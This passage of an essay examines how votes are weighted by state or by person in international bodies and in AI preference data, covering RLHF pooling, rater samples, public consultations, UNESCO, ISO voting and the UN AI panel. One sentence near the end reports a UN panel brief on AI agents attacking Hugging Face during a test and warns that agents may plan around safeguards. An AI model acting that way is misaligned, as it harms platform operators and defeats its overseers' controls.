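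Weighting states by population can make this worse. China has no competitive national elections. Its government has 0.5% of the votes in the General Assembly, and would have 4.5% with square-root weights and 17% with weights proportional to population. Proportional weights would therefore multiply an unelected government's share of the votes by 33 without giving any Chinese citizen a vote. This objection applies to giving governments more votes for larger populations, not to counting persons directly. But direct counting may also fail in a dictatorship, because people may be afraid to answer honestly.

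One response is to count only governments that answer to their people. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2011), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane look for a standard more demanding than state consent alone but less demanding than the full democracy expected within a state. According to Schaffer's summary in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (2010), the standard includes the continuing consent of democratic states and respect for basic human rights. Christiano similarly requires states to be highly representative, although he sets the problem aside in his article on trade.

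Excluding unelected governments would stop them from misusing their people's votes, but it would also leave those people with no representation in decisions that affect them, such as those about trade or the climate. For a cosmopolitan, this is a serious drawback, because people who already have no say at home would lose even a poor representative abroad. Other states would also have an incentive to disqualify their opponents.

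Elections do not fully solve the problem. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig report that in most EU countries, national parliaments have only weak powers over how their governments vote on EU laws.

### Minorities and peoples without a state

Treating states equally is different from treating peoples equally. When Cheneval and Schimmelfennig wrote, Estonians had their own representatives in the EU and an official EU language, while the much more numerous Catalans had neither, because Estonia is a state and Catalonia is part of Spain. The tens of millions of Kurds, who live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, have no vote of their own in the General Assembly, and neither does the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, which has over 200 million people.

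One state, one vote gives nothing directly to small peoples inside large states, and it can strengthen a government they are in conflict with. Anyone who defends equal votes for states as protection for small peoples therefore has to explain why these peoples should go without that protection.

A consistent rule of one people, one vote would need an official list of peoples. States are easy to count, but they are a poor substitute for peoples. Pogge doubts that anyone could draw up such a list well, because borders often do not match languages, cultures or shared histories, and whether a group counts as a people is a matter of degree. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig see an advantage in the EU's lack of an official list of minorities, since a list would exclude any group not on it.

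Counting persons gives a Catalan and an Estonian the same weight without deciding whether either group is a people. It also lets members of a minority join with people abroad who share their views, which they cannot do if a national delegate votes for them, though they may still never win.

### Whether two large countries would dominate

India and China together have about 35% of the population of UN members, so they would not be a majority even if everyone in both countries agreed. This weakens the common objection that counting persons would let the two countries rule the world. The table shows how much support a proposal would need in the other 191 members to win a majority of all persons.

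| Support in India and China | Support needed elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 63% | 43% |
| 75% | 37% |
| 100% | 23% |

The second row is a rough guess at an ordinary case. If differences between countries account for 10% of the variation in people's opinions, as in the Global Preferences Survey, a typical national split is about 63 to 37. Even if majorities of that size in India and China were on the same side, they would reduce the support needed elsewhere by only seven points.

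When votes are weighted by population, most of the danger of domination by large countries comes from governments casting their countries' votes as blocs, not from counting persons. If the delegates of India and China voted the same way, they would bring 35% of the world's votes to one side, even if only 51% of people in each country agreed. A proposal they supported would then need only 23% of the remaining votes for a majority, just as if everyone in both countries had supported it.

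The fear that large countries would outweigh small ones in a count of persons is more reasonable on questions where people in the same country agree, such as a border dispute or a tax that would fall on one region. On these questions, a large, united country would have great influence and its small neighbour would have almost none.

### What happens when a country splits

A country's people do not become more numerous when it divides into several states. One way to test a rule is to ask whether their total weight changes. If a country with n people has a weight of n^a, and it divides into k equal parts, each part has a weight of (n/k)^a. Together, the k parts have

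k × (n/k)^a = k^(1−a) × n^a

so the split multiplies the total weight by k^(1−a). Under one state, one vote, the multiplier is k. Under square-root weights, it is √k. If persons are counted, it is 1, and the new border changes nothing.

The Soviet Union is the clearest example, since it broke up into fifteen states. Their populations at the 1989 census ranged from 1.6 million in Estonia to about 147 million in Russia, so the multipliers for square-root weights and for a = 0.9 are smaller than they would be for fifteen equal parts.

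| Exponent | Fifteen equal parts | The fifteen Soviet republics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one state, one vote) | 15 | 15 |
| 1/2 (square root) | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 (persons) | 1 | 1 |

When the Soviet Union broke up, its territory went from three votes in the General Assembly to fifteen. It had started with three because Ukraine and Byelorussia held separate seats. Those seats showed that equal votes for states can reward a country for dividing only on paper, since Moscow controlled both republics and they voted with it.

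A defender of one state, one vote can reply that a real split also changes who votes together. In March 2022, the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw its forces from Ukraine. Of the fifteen former Soviet republics, six voted in favour, Russia and Belarus voted against, four abstained and three did not vote. It would be strange to treat them as a single bloc that had gained twelve votes.

This reply justifies some increase in weight, but not a fifteenfold one. Weights proportional to the square root of population, which suit people who vote independently, give the former Soviet republics together about three times the weight the Soviet Union had. If compatriots think alike to the degree that American elections suggest, the best exponent for population is about 0.9, and the increase is only about 20%.

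Someone who believes in the equality of peoples could defend the full increase by saying that Estonians and Armenians were already peoples before 1991, so the earlier count was wrong and the later one is right. But by the same reasoning, Catalans and Kurds should have votes now, so the defence does not support equal votes for existing states.

Merging countries has the opposite effect. The EU's 27 members have 14% of the votes in the General Assembly. If they became a single state, they would have one vote out of 167, although their people and opinions would be unchanged. Governments are unlikely to break up or merge their countries for the sake of UN votes, but these cases show how much a person's weight depends on where borders happen to run.

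### Extra weight, rights and vetoes

The strongest reason for giving small countries extra weight is to protect them from permanent defeat, which happens when members of a small group agree with each other, disagree with most other people, and face the same division repeatedly. Small numbers alone do not cause it, because when opinions on a question cut across borders, a Tuvaluan is on the winning side about as often as an Indian, even in a count of persons.

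Giving every state an equal vote does little to protect a small state that stands alone. Suppose the General Assembly could make binding laws and considered opening Tuvalu's waters to foreign fishing fleets. Tuvalu would have more voting weight per person than any other country but could still lose by 192 votes to 1. To block a two-thirds decision, it would need 64 other states on its side. Equal votes do help small states when many of them want the same thing, as low-lying islands often do in climate negotiations.

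Counting states gives small states extra weight on every subject, even where their people have no special need for protection. Tuvalu, for example, has as much say as India over the UN budget or a conflict on another continent.

A right can protect a small country more precisely than extra votes can. A rule that no majority may take a country's fishing waters would protect Tuvalu however votes were divided, and would leave persons' votes equal on everything else. Rights can also protect groups that have no state, for example by guaranteeing the use of their language in schools and courts. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig consider the EU effective at protecting members of minorities through individual rights, although it does not give those minorities their own states.

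However, someone has to interpret and enforce rights, so the question of how to weight states and persons arises again when governments choose the judges. In demoicracy, the highest court has to represent citizens and statespeoples equally. Enforcement can also be uneven. According to Cheneval and Schimmelfennig, the EU required new members to meet stricter standards on minorities than some older members met.

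A veto works without judges, but it lets one member block all the others. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig limit this power by allowing vetoes only on entry into the union and changes to its basic rules, so ordinary laws can pass without unanimity. Christiano's requirement that states explain their refusals has a similar purpose. Both arrangements protect small countries without giving their citizens more weight in every decision.

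States with equal vetoes can still have unequal power, as the founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO) showed. Its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, decided by consensus, so every member could block a deal. When many developing countries opposed new agreements on intellectual property and services in the early 1990s, the United States and the European Community, the EU's forerunner, planned to leave the old agreement and set up a new one that included everything they wanted. The developing countries accepted because, if they had refused to join, they would have lost the benefits of more than forty years of negotiations.

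In Christiano's account, developing countries gained something, but most of the benefits went to rich ones. The United States and the European Community produced about half of the world's output with far less than half of its people, and they could walk away without losing much. He concludes that, in general, the side with less at stake in a voluntary agreement usually has more power, although fairness requires that the side with more at stake have more.

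Christiano suggests sharing information with poorer countries, some of which could afford to send only one representative, and forming stronger coalitions among them. Such coalitions later helped soften the effects of the intellectual property agreement, but India, China and Brazil led them, and many of the least developed countries felt poorly represented.

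## Preference data and public consultations for AI models

AI developers often settle how much weight each country gets without discussion, when they decide whose opinions to collect, whereas governments negotiate over weights openly, sometimes for decades. *Preference data* are people's judgements of AI answers, or of the principles an AI model should follow, and developers use them to train and evaluate models. Every such collection gives each country a weight, even if that weight is zero. If a developer simply adds up the judgements, a country that supplies 30% of them has 30% of the weight.

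### From judgements to behaviour

The most common way to train a model on preference data is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare answers to the same request, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) object in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that this merges everyone's preferences into a single reward model, even when those preferences conflict.

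Suppose raters choose between an answer that follows some rule and one that breaks it. In the usual version of the method, the reward model gives the two answers scores that differ by d and predicts that a share

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

of raters will prefer the first. Training adjusts d until p matches the share in the whole pool. If 42.5% of the pool prefers the answer that follows the rule, d is −0.30. If 64.5% does, d is +0.60. The main model then learns to favour whichever answer scores higher. Developers usually limit how far this training can change the model, but a different set of country weights can still reverse its behaviour if it moves the pool across 50%.

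### Who has taken part

Early projects differed in what they counted. The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, but anyone could take part, so the weights depended on who found the site. In 2023, Anthropic's GlobalOpinionQA compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in one country at a time, which made the country the unit. Only Americans took part when members of the public helped write principles for an Anthropic model, according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale.

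Later projects recruited participants more deliberately. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to AI models on topics of their choice and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". All spoke English and had signed up with Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Two samples matched British and American census data on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 national studies, with quotas meant to represent each region about equally.

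The British and American samples had quotas of at least 300 people each and made up at least 40% of the planned pool, although the two countries have about 5% of the world's people. If the samples are equally large, a Briton also has five times the weight of an American. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards these two countries. It arose because the recruitment service could provide census-matched samples only for them.

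The researchers pooled ratings without adjusting for population to rank 21 models. The ranking changed with the pool:

- Google's palm-2 fell four places when only participants in the United States counted.
- llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia.
- mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa.

Some of this is noise, since random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

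In another test, Kirk and colleagues let small groups of Americans pick a model for everyone. Models picked by groups of 100 white participants seemed to suit the whole population slightly better on average than those picked by representative groups, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was people's first choice in only 45% of the comparisons that included it.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, a team based mainly at Meta, had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday requests in a local language and chose among four answers that reflected different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone who is grieving.

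The preference data cover five countries and are reported country by country, so no country outweighs another. Pooling the answers would require a choice of weights. Pooling 3,000 people from each country, for example, would give an Italian about 25 times the weight of an Indian. The five countries have about a quarter of the world's people, and people elsewhere have no weight under any method.

Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within each country but little difference between countries on the two main dimensions of values they measured. For requests like those in the study, weighting by country hardly matters, because it can change a total only if national averages differ.

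The team also published 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. If training treats every comparison equally, the unit of weight is the comparison, and someone who makes 201 has three times as much weight as the median annotator.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four answers to each. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. About a third lived in the United States, so a US resident had about 11 times the weight of the average person elsewhere. The company looked for preferences "shared across the crowd" and mentions no adjustment for population,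 so the unit of weight was in effect the individual rater.

To find disagreements, OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the existing Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, but this average also depends on the weights. If Americans agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, the average in this pool would be 80%, but weighting by population would lower it to about 76%.

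Researchers then turned disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants did not vote on the final proposals, and the result was a recommendation, like most General Assembly resolutions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in such public feedback, so later rounds could use different weights.

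The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* are online consultations that AI companies and governments can use in their decisions. Participants join through Prolific and discuss questions for 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform for large group conversations. According to Prolific, 1,000 people from more than 70 countries take part every two months.

The Collective Intelligence Project describes its sample as stratified and representative, meaning it recruits set numbers of people from different groups. If those numbers are proportional to national populations, weighting participants equally comes close to weighting all persons equally. But a sample of 1,000 has only one participant for every 8.3 million people in the world, so India would have about 178 participants and nearly half of the UN's members would have fewer than one on average.

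Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that nearly one in five of "the global public" consider a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable. A figure like this may combine countries with very different views, so readers can't interpret it without knowing how the countries were weighted.

| Source | Participants | How the results combine countries |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | By rater, with some separate results by region |
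| Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 people in five countries | Separately for each country |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | By rater |
| Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 people per round from around 70 countries | One share for the whole sample |

### One rule, four totals

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 raters in three countries whether a model's shared default should include a certain rule. Country A has 1.4 billion people, 70% of whom support the rule, and supplies 100 raters. Country B has 300 million people, 40% of whom support it, and supplies 800 raters. Country C has 10 million people, 35% of whom support it, and supplies 100 raters. Each total below is found by multiplying each country's level of support by its weight and adding the three results.

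| Weights | A | B | C | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By rater | 10% | 80% | 10% | 42.5% |
| By country | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 48.3% |
| By square root of population | 64.6% | 29.9% | 5.5% | 59.1% |
| By person | 81.9% | 17.5% | 0.6% | 64.5% |

The rule fails if the developer counts raters or countries and passes under the other two methods, even though people's opinions are the same in every case. The total by rater is lowest because most raters came from B, perhaps only because it was easy to recruit there.

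The developer can correct this afterwards if the data include each rater's country of residence. To weight people equally, it multiplies each answer by the country's share of the population divided by that country's share of the raters. An answer from A then counts 8.2 times, one from B 0.22 times and one from C 0.06 times. In training, the developer can multiply each comparison's effect on the reward model by the same factors.

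This correction makes the total less precise, because A's 100 raters now have 82% of the weight. If the raters are random samples of their countries, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 7. The rule still has clear majority support, since 64.5% minus 7 points is well above half.

Unrepresentative raters are a bigger problem. Population weights correct the balance between countries but can magnify a bias within a large one. Each rater in A now represents 14 million people. Suppose the 100 raters are mostly educated city-dwellers who read English, and support in the whole country is only 45%. Then true support among all persons is 44.1% and the rule should fail.

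### Answers that nobody gets to choose

Weighting also cannot help people whose preferred answer is not among the options. Members of a parliament can propose amendments, but most raters can only choose from a list that the developer provides.

Zhang and colleagues examined 21 models' answers to everyday requests. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model produced four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values, so raters who preferred such an answer usually had none to choose.

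Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this share to 60%. In further experiments, models trained on preference data from such sets learned to follow a chosen set of values much more successfully than models trained on data from ordinary sets. A model rated the answers in those experiments, so they show what models can learn from more varied answers but not how people would rate them.

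The researchers who select requests have similar power over the agenda. OpenAI chose its requests in advance and acknowledges that this choice shaped the feedback. A company that asked mostly about politeness would learn little about religion, however carefully it weighted the replies.

### Why the square root loses its main justification

Penrose's square-root weights are meant to correct for delegates who cast a whole country's weight as a bloc. But when a developer asks people directly, each answer is counted separately. The 40% of people in country B who support the rule count as supporters, even though most people in their country oppose it.

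Giving each person equal weight then gives everyone the same chance of tipping the result. Under square-root weights, someone in C would have nearly 12 times the weight of someone in A, with no disadvantage at home to offset it, so the two-tier argument for the square root no longer applies. Someone who believes that peoples are equal can still argue for giving small countries extra weight, but needs a different reason from Penrose's.

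A developer can also recreate the two-tier problem by first finding each country's majority view and then combining the three results. A then counts as one vote for the rule, B and C count as two against it, and the minority views within each country are lost. Even then, weighting countries roughly by population would usually be best, because people in the same country tend to think alike.

Square roots are still useful for deciding how many people to interview. If the developer divided its 1,000 raters in proportion to population, C would have only six, too few to measure opinion there. Dividing them in proportion to the square root of population would give A 646, B 299 and C 55. If their answers were then weighted by population, the global estimate would have a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the proportional sample. The developer could therefore learn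 much more about small countries while losing little precision in the global estimate.

Preference data also differs from a parliament in ways that favour neither states nor persons. Raters do not answer to voters and cannot trade concessions on one subject for gains on another. A scale like the one Kirk and colleagues used lets people show how strongly they feel, which an ordinary vote does not. But two people may mean different things by the same rating, and adding ratings gives more weight to those who use the ends of the scale.

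### Country and other social traits

Weighting by country makes sense only if people's country helps predict their views. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested this for how well models match European opinion. They used European Social Survey answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, collected in 2023 and 2024. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek the same questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer.

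For each person and question, they calculated

fit = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

and then averaged over the questions. If someone answers 2 on a six-point scale and the model answers 5, the fit is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

A person's country alone explained about as much of the variation in fit as 15 social traits together. Country and social traits combined explained considerably more than either alone. The models more closely fitted people who were richer, better educated or from more western countries. Differences in the traits of countries' populations did not account for the differences between countries.

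These results measure how far people are from particular models, not how much values vary between countries. The researchers also asked the models only in English and left out eight questions, many of them controversial, that at least one model always refused to answer. The models' answers might match different groups on those subjects.

Still, the finding is a problem for any developer that corrects only for nationality. A pool with the right number of Indians may favour the people whom models already fit best if nearly all of those Indians have university degrees. Correcting only for education would miss the separate effect of country, as in a pool that matches the world's levels of education but contains only Americans. These data are a reason to balance raters by both country and education, although using more categories leaves fewer raters in each.

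Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight countries by population because they did not want the largest ones to drive the results. This is reasonable for a study of which groups a model fits poorly. A developer choosing a rule for everyone has a different purpose, so it cannot justify equal weights for countries by citing their use in research.

### Local variants and the shared default

A parliament usually has to pass one law for everyone under its authority, but an AI developer can let some behaviour vary.

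Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the instructions that the 1,500 PRISM participants had written for an ideal AI model and found that people often separated what it should do "by default" from what it should do "if requested". Truthfulness was mentioned by 49% of participants, and every other value by fewer than a quarter. Some wanted a model to behave like a human and others did not. If each user can choose, there is no need to count how many people hold each view on that question.

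National variants reduce disagreement much less than individual choice does. In the three-country example, adopting the rule everywhere satisfies 64.5% of people. If A adopts it while B and C do not, each country's majority gets its way, but the share of satisfied people rises only to 68.2%. The other 31.8% disagree with the majority in their own country. If every user could choose, everyone could have what they wanted, as long as no one's choice affected anyone else.

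Some variants appear without anyone choosing them. Zhang and colleagues found that certain models gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English. An Indian user who switches between the two languages may therefore get answers that reflect different values, although no Indian institution or group of users asked for this.

Local settings are easiest to justify where the correct answer depends on local facts. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable without saying where they live. Kazeev and Phan would also let advice vary where cultures make different reasonable choices, such as how much to rely on family in old age. A model can infer the context from the user's language or location, or ask.

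*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a similar division in a mathematical model, representing each person's values as a list of numbers, some for global values and others for values specific to one group. In its simulations, personal assistants that held users too closely to their past values could keep them from adapting when circumstances changed. This result comes from assumed equations rather than observations of real users. If it holds, a national variant based on an old survey could help preserve the opinions it was meant to reflect.

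National variants of a model work poorly when their effects cross borders. Suppose country A's version writes malicious software on request, while the versions in B and C refuse. Criminals in A can attack computers in all three countries, so the most permissive version determines everyone's risk. The same is true if one version will mass-produce propaganda aimed at voters abroad. OpenAI considered the danger of mass manipulation in its internal review because participants who judge single answers cannot observe it.

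The views of people who never use the model also matter for decisions like these. A developer that weights countries by number of users or by the revenue they bring in leaves out many of the people at risk. The choice between counting states and counting persons matters most for these decisions because the shared default has to settle them for everyone.

### When large populations hold illiberal views

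Kazeev and Phan object to basing AI behaviour on what most people prefer, regardless of who measures those preferences. Very large populations hold views that AI companies publicly reject, and on some questions they probably outnumber those who disagree. Kazeev and Phan cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide believe children need physical punishment, and surveys in which majorities in much of the Middle East, Africa and Eurasia reject homosexuality. They argue that a developer aiming to follow such preferences would have to either endorse these views where they are common or overrule them.

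Their figures are weaker evidence against counting persons than they seem. If only 30% of adults think children need physical punishment, most adults worldwide do not. The figure of "well over two billion adults" who reject homosexuality comes from adding up the populations of countries where a majority rejects it. Like a bloc vote, this counts the people in those countries who disagree with the majority as if they agreed, and two billion is still only about a third of the world's adults.

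The objection is stronger against national variants, because a view held by 30% of the world's people loses in a worldwide count but wins in every country where it has a majority. Counting states offers no reliable protection either. Same-sex relations are a crime in 67 countries, which is about a third of all states and enough to block a decision that needs two-thirds.

Still, the objection does not depend on these examples, because an unjust view could win a majority under any weighting. Neuman (2026) notes in *Justice After Identity* that strong public support for a discriminatory policy does not make it just.

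Illiberal majorities are no argument against counting persons, because rights can limit a count of opinions, just as they can protect a small country from being outvoted. A developer could rule out certain behaviours in advance, such as helping someone persecute people for their religion or sexuality, and let people's preferences decide among the remaining options. The limit would be the same whether the developer counted raters, states or persons.

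Kazeev and Phan propose a different kind of limit, allowing cultural variation only once models meet a standard of competence within constraints of accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. They choose these standards because they can be tested by something other than popularity. For example, a factual claim can be right or wrong whatever people think of it.

This floor does not settle some of their own examples, such as physical punishment of children at home, which is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model could accurately describe the evidence of harm, break no law and still explain to a parent how to punish a child physically. Ruling that out requires a further principle, such as a child's right to protection from violence.

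Someone also has to decide which rights go on the list. Kazeev and Phan accept that their floor comes from a particular tradition, and they want developers to publish it, explain it and let affected communities challenge it. The list could also come from human rights treaties, although states negotiated those. In practice, company staff already set limits. OpenAI set aside some of its participants' proposals on principle.

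A company could use limits on aggregate preferences to overrule any result it dislikes, but preferences without limits are not necessarily more democratic. Kazeev and Phan point out that, in practice, aligning a model with aggregate preferences means following whichever people the developer's annotation budget happened to cover. Better sampling and population weights could address much of that criticism, but they would not make an unjust result acceptable.

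A list of rights would still leave people with difficult decisions, because rights can conflict. In OpenAI's consultation, participants differed most from the existing rules on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. On such subjects, one person's freedom to speak or seek information may conflict with another's protection from harm, and people who accept both rights can disagree about how to balance them.

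## Bodies of states that make decisions about AI

A company can choose new country weights each time it collects preference data. When governments decide about AI together, they mostly use voting rules that an existing organisation adopted for other purposes. In the UN system and international standards bodies, these rules give every country one vote.

### UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021

In November 2021, the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Each member has one vote in UNESCO's General Conference. A recommendation needs a simple majority, while a two-thirds majority is needed for a convention, which binds the states that ratify it.

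The members adopted the text by consensus, and a unanimous decision is the same under any voting weights. The weights could have affected only the earlier negotiations over wording, when governments knew who could outvote whom.

The Recommendation opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance and asks governments to assess how AI systems affect people's rights. UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit a recommendation to their national authorities within a year, but those authorities may decide to do nothing. Developers have to follow the text only where a government turns it into law.

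Every UNESCO member supported the Recommendation in 2021, but the United States had left at the end of 2018 and had no vote. Many of the leading AI developers are based there, so its government is the one best placed to apply the Recommendation to them. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

### Ballots on technical standards

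The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some of these bodies are government agencies and others are private associations. Company employees often sit on the national committees that decide how to vote. The unit of weight is therefore the country, but its government does not necessarily control the vote.

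A draft standard passes only if at least two-thirds of the votes from bodies that participate in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical reasons do not count.

Suppose 30 participating bodies vote 21 to 9 in favour, and nobody else votes. The draft passes the first test with 70% but fails the second, because 30% of the votes are against. If ten other national bodies also vote in favour, only 9 of 40 votes (22.5%) are against, and the draft passes. When only participating bodies vote, a draft needs three-quarters of the votes.

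The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, such as assessing risks, assigning responsibilities and keeping records. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. The standard is voluntary, although a customer can require certification in a contract and a government can refer to the standard in law. It concerns a company's procedures more than its model's behaviour, so models from two certified developers could give opposite answers to the same question about religion.

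### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve for three years and review existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other groups. Both deal only with non-military AI.

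The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its official record. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, told the Assembly that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but still wanted developing countries fully included, the United Nations reported in *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

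Neither body can give orders to a state or a developer. The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Dialogue ends with a summary by its two chairs. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The delegations did not have to reach a decision, so there was no need to weight them.

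The panel's membership rules come closer to counting states than persons. The Secretary-General recommends a list of 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality, so India and China can each have at most 5% of the members, although they have 18% and 17% of the world's population. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* lists two American and two Chinese experts on the first panel. The United States therefore has four times as many members per person as China.

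Weight per head matters less here than in a parliament, because the experts serve in a personal capacity and are supposed to assess evidence. But governments also have to trust the results. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for 134 developing countries, argues that such panels lose authority unless they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. Limiting the number of experts of each nationality helps with legitimacy, and it need not harm credibility if enough qualified people apply from many countries.

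The panel's first thematic brief covered an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that OpenAI had started. The panel warned that safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. On the day the brief appeared, 22 countries adopted a declaration pointing to the need for an independent supervisory body. If governments gave such a body power over developers, they would have to agree on how to weight votes, which the panel and the Dialogue have not needed to do.

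### Recounting the vote of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had requested a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against the list, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated. Members voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject only that expert.

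The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and 72 of its 193 members did not take part. Abstentions don't count under the Assembly's rules, so the list won 98% of the votes. Even if all 72 absent members had voted against it, it would have passed by 117 to 74.

The UN's account does not name the 117 supporters, but a recount can still show the lowest support they could have had under other weights. By population, support would be lowest if they were the 117 least populous members, excluding the four that opposed the list or abstained. Those states would have about 520 million people on Worldometer's 2026 figures, compared with about 356 million in the United States and Paraguay. The second row of the table instead adds up the square roots of the countries' populations.

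| Weights | Against | In favour, at least | Share in favour, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 2 | 117 | 98% |
| Square root of population | 21,300 | 210,000 | 91% |
| Population | 356 million | 520 million | 59% |

The list would have won a simple majority under all three rules, whichever 117 states supported it. The Star Tribune reports that China voted in favour, so the actual margin by population was much larger than the table's minimum. Even if the other 116 supporters were the least populous of the possible ones, the share in favour would be at least 84% by population and 92% by square root of population.

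A different threshold could have mattered more than a different unit. Under Schwartzberg's double majority, the list would also have needed the support of members with more than half of the population, or about 4.1 billion people. China and 116 small states together have 1.9 billion, so the result would have depended on how many other large countries attended and voted in favour. With the IMF's voting weights and its 85% threshold, the United States could have blocked the list alone.

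The recount also holds each government's vote fixed. If votes had been weighted by population, large countries would have had more reason to attend, and the Secretary-General might have proposed a different list.

### Intelsat as a model for building AI

The stakes would be higher in an organisation that built advanced AI itself. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks for a precedent in the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought, a research organisation, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match the best human experts at practically any economically valuable mental work.

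The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites, and they received a share of the profits and access to the technology. Their votes depended on how much they used the system, which the founders at first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States had the most traffic, and it gained more votes from a rule that counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii. It started with 60.1% of the votes.

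States that joined later could hold at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. Forethought says this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. The figures do not quite match, since 83% of a 60.1% starting share is 49.9%, but a starting share of 61% would give 50.6%.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American majority. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the United States also needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the extra share required fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with only those three partners. Nothing could pass without the United States, but in practice members made most decisions unanimously.

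Permanent agreements replaced this system in 1973 and limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the satellites. They also divided power between bodies with different units of weight:

- In the Assembly of Parties, every member state had one vote.
- On the Board of Governors, which ran the organisation from day to day, representation depended on each investor's share.

A third body, the Meeting of Signatories, brought together the companies and public agencies that had invested. Equal votes and votes by investment mostly applied to different subjects, whereas a double majority requires two counts on the same decision.

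### What the Intelsat model would mean for AI

Forethought recommends the early version of Intelsat as a model, in which the United States had the most control, because it thinks any feasible project has to be attractive to the United States. A small group of allies would negotiate first and sign an interim agreement. Weighted votes would give the United States primary control, but important decisions would require some allied support. Other countries could join later, perhaps with less access to the technology.

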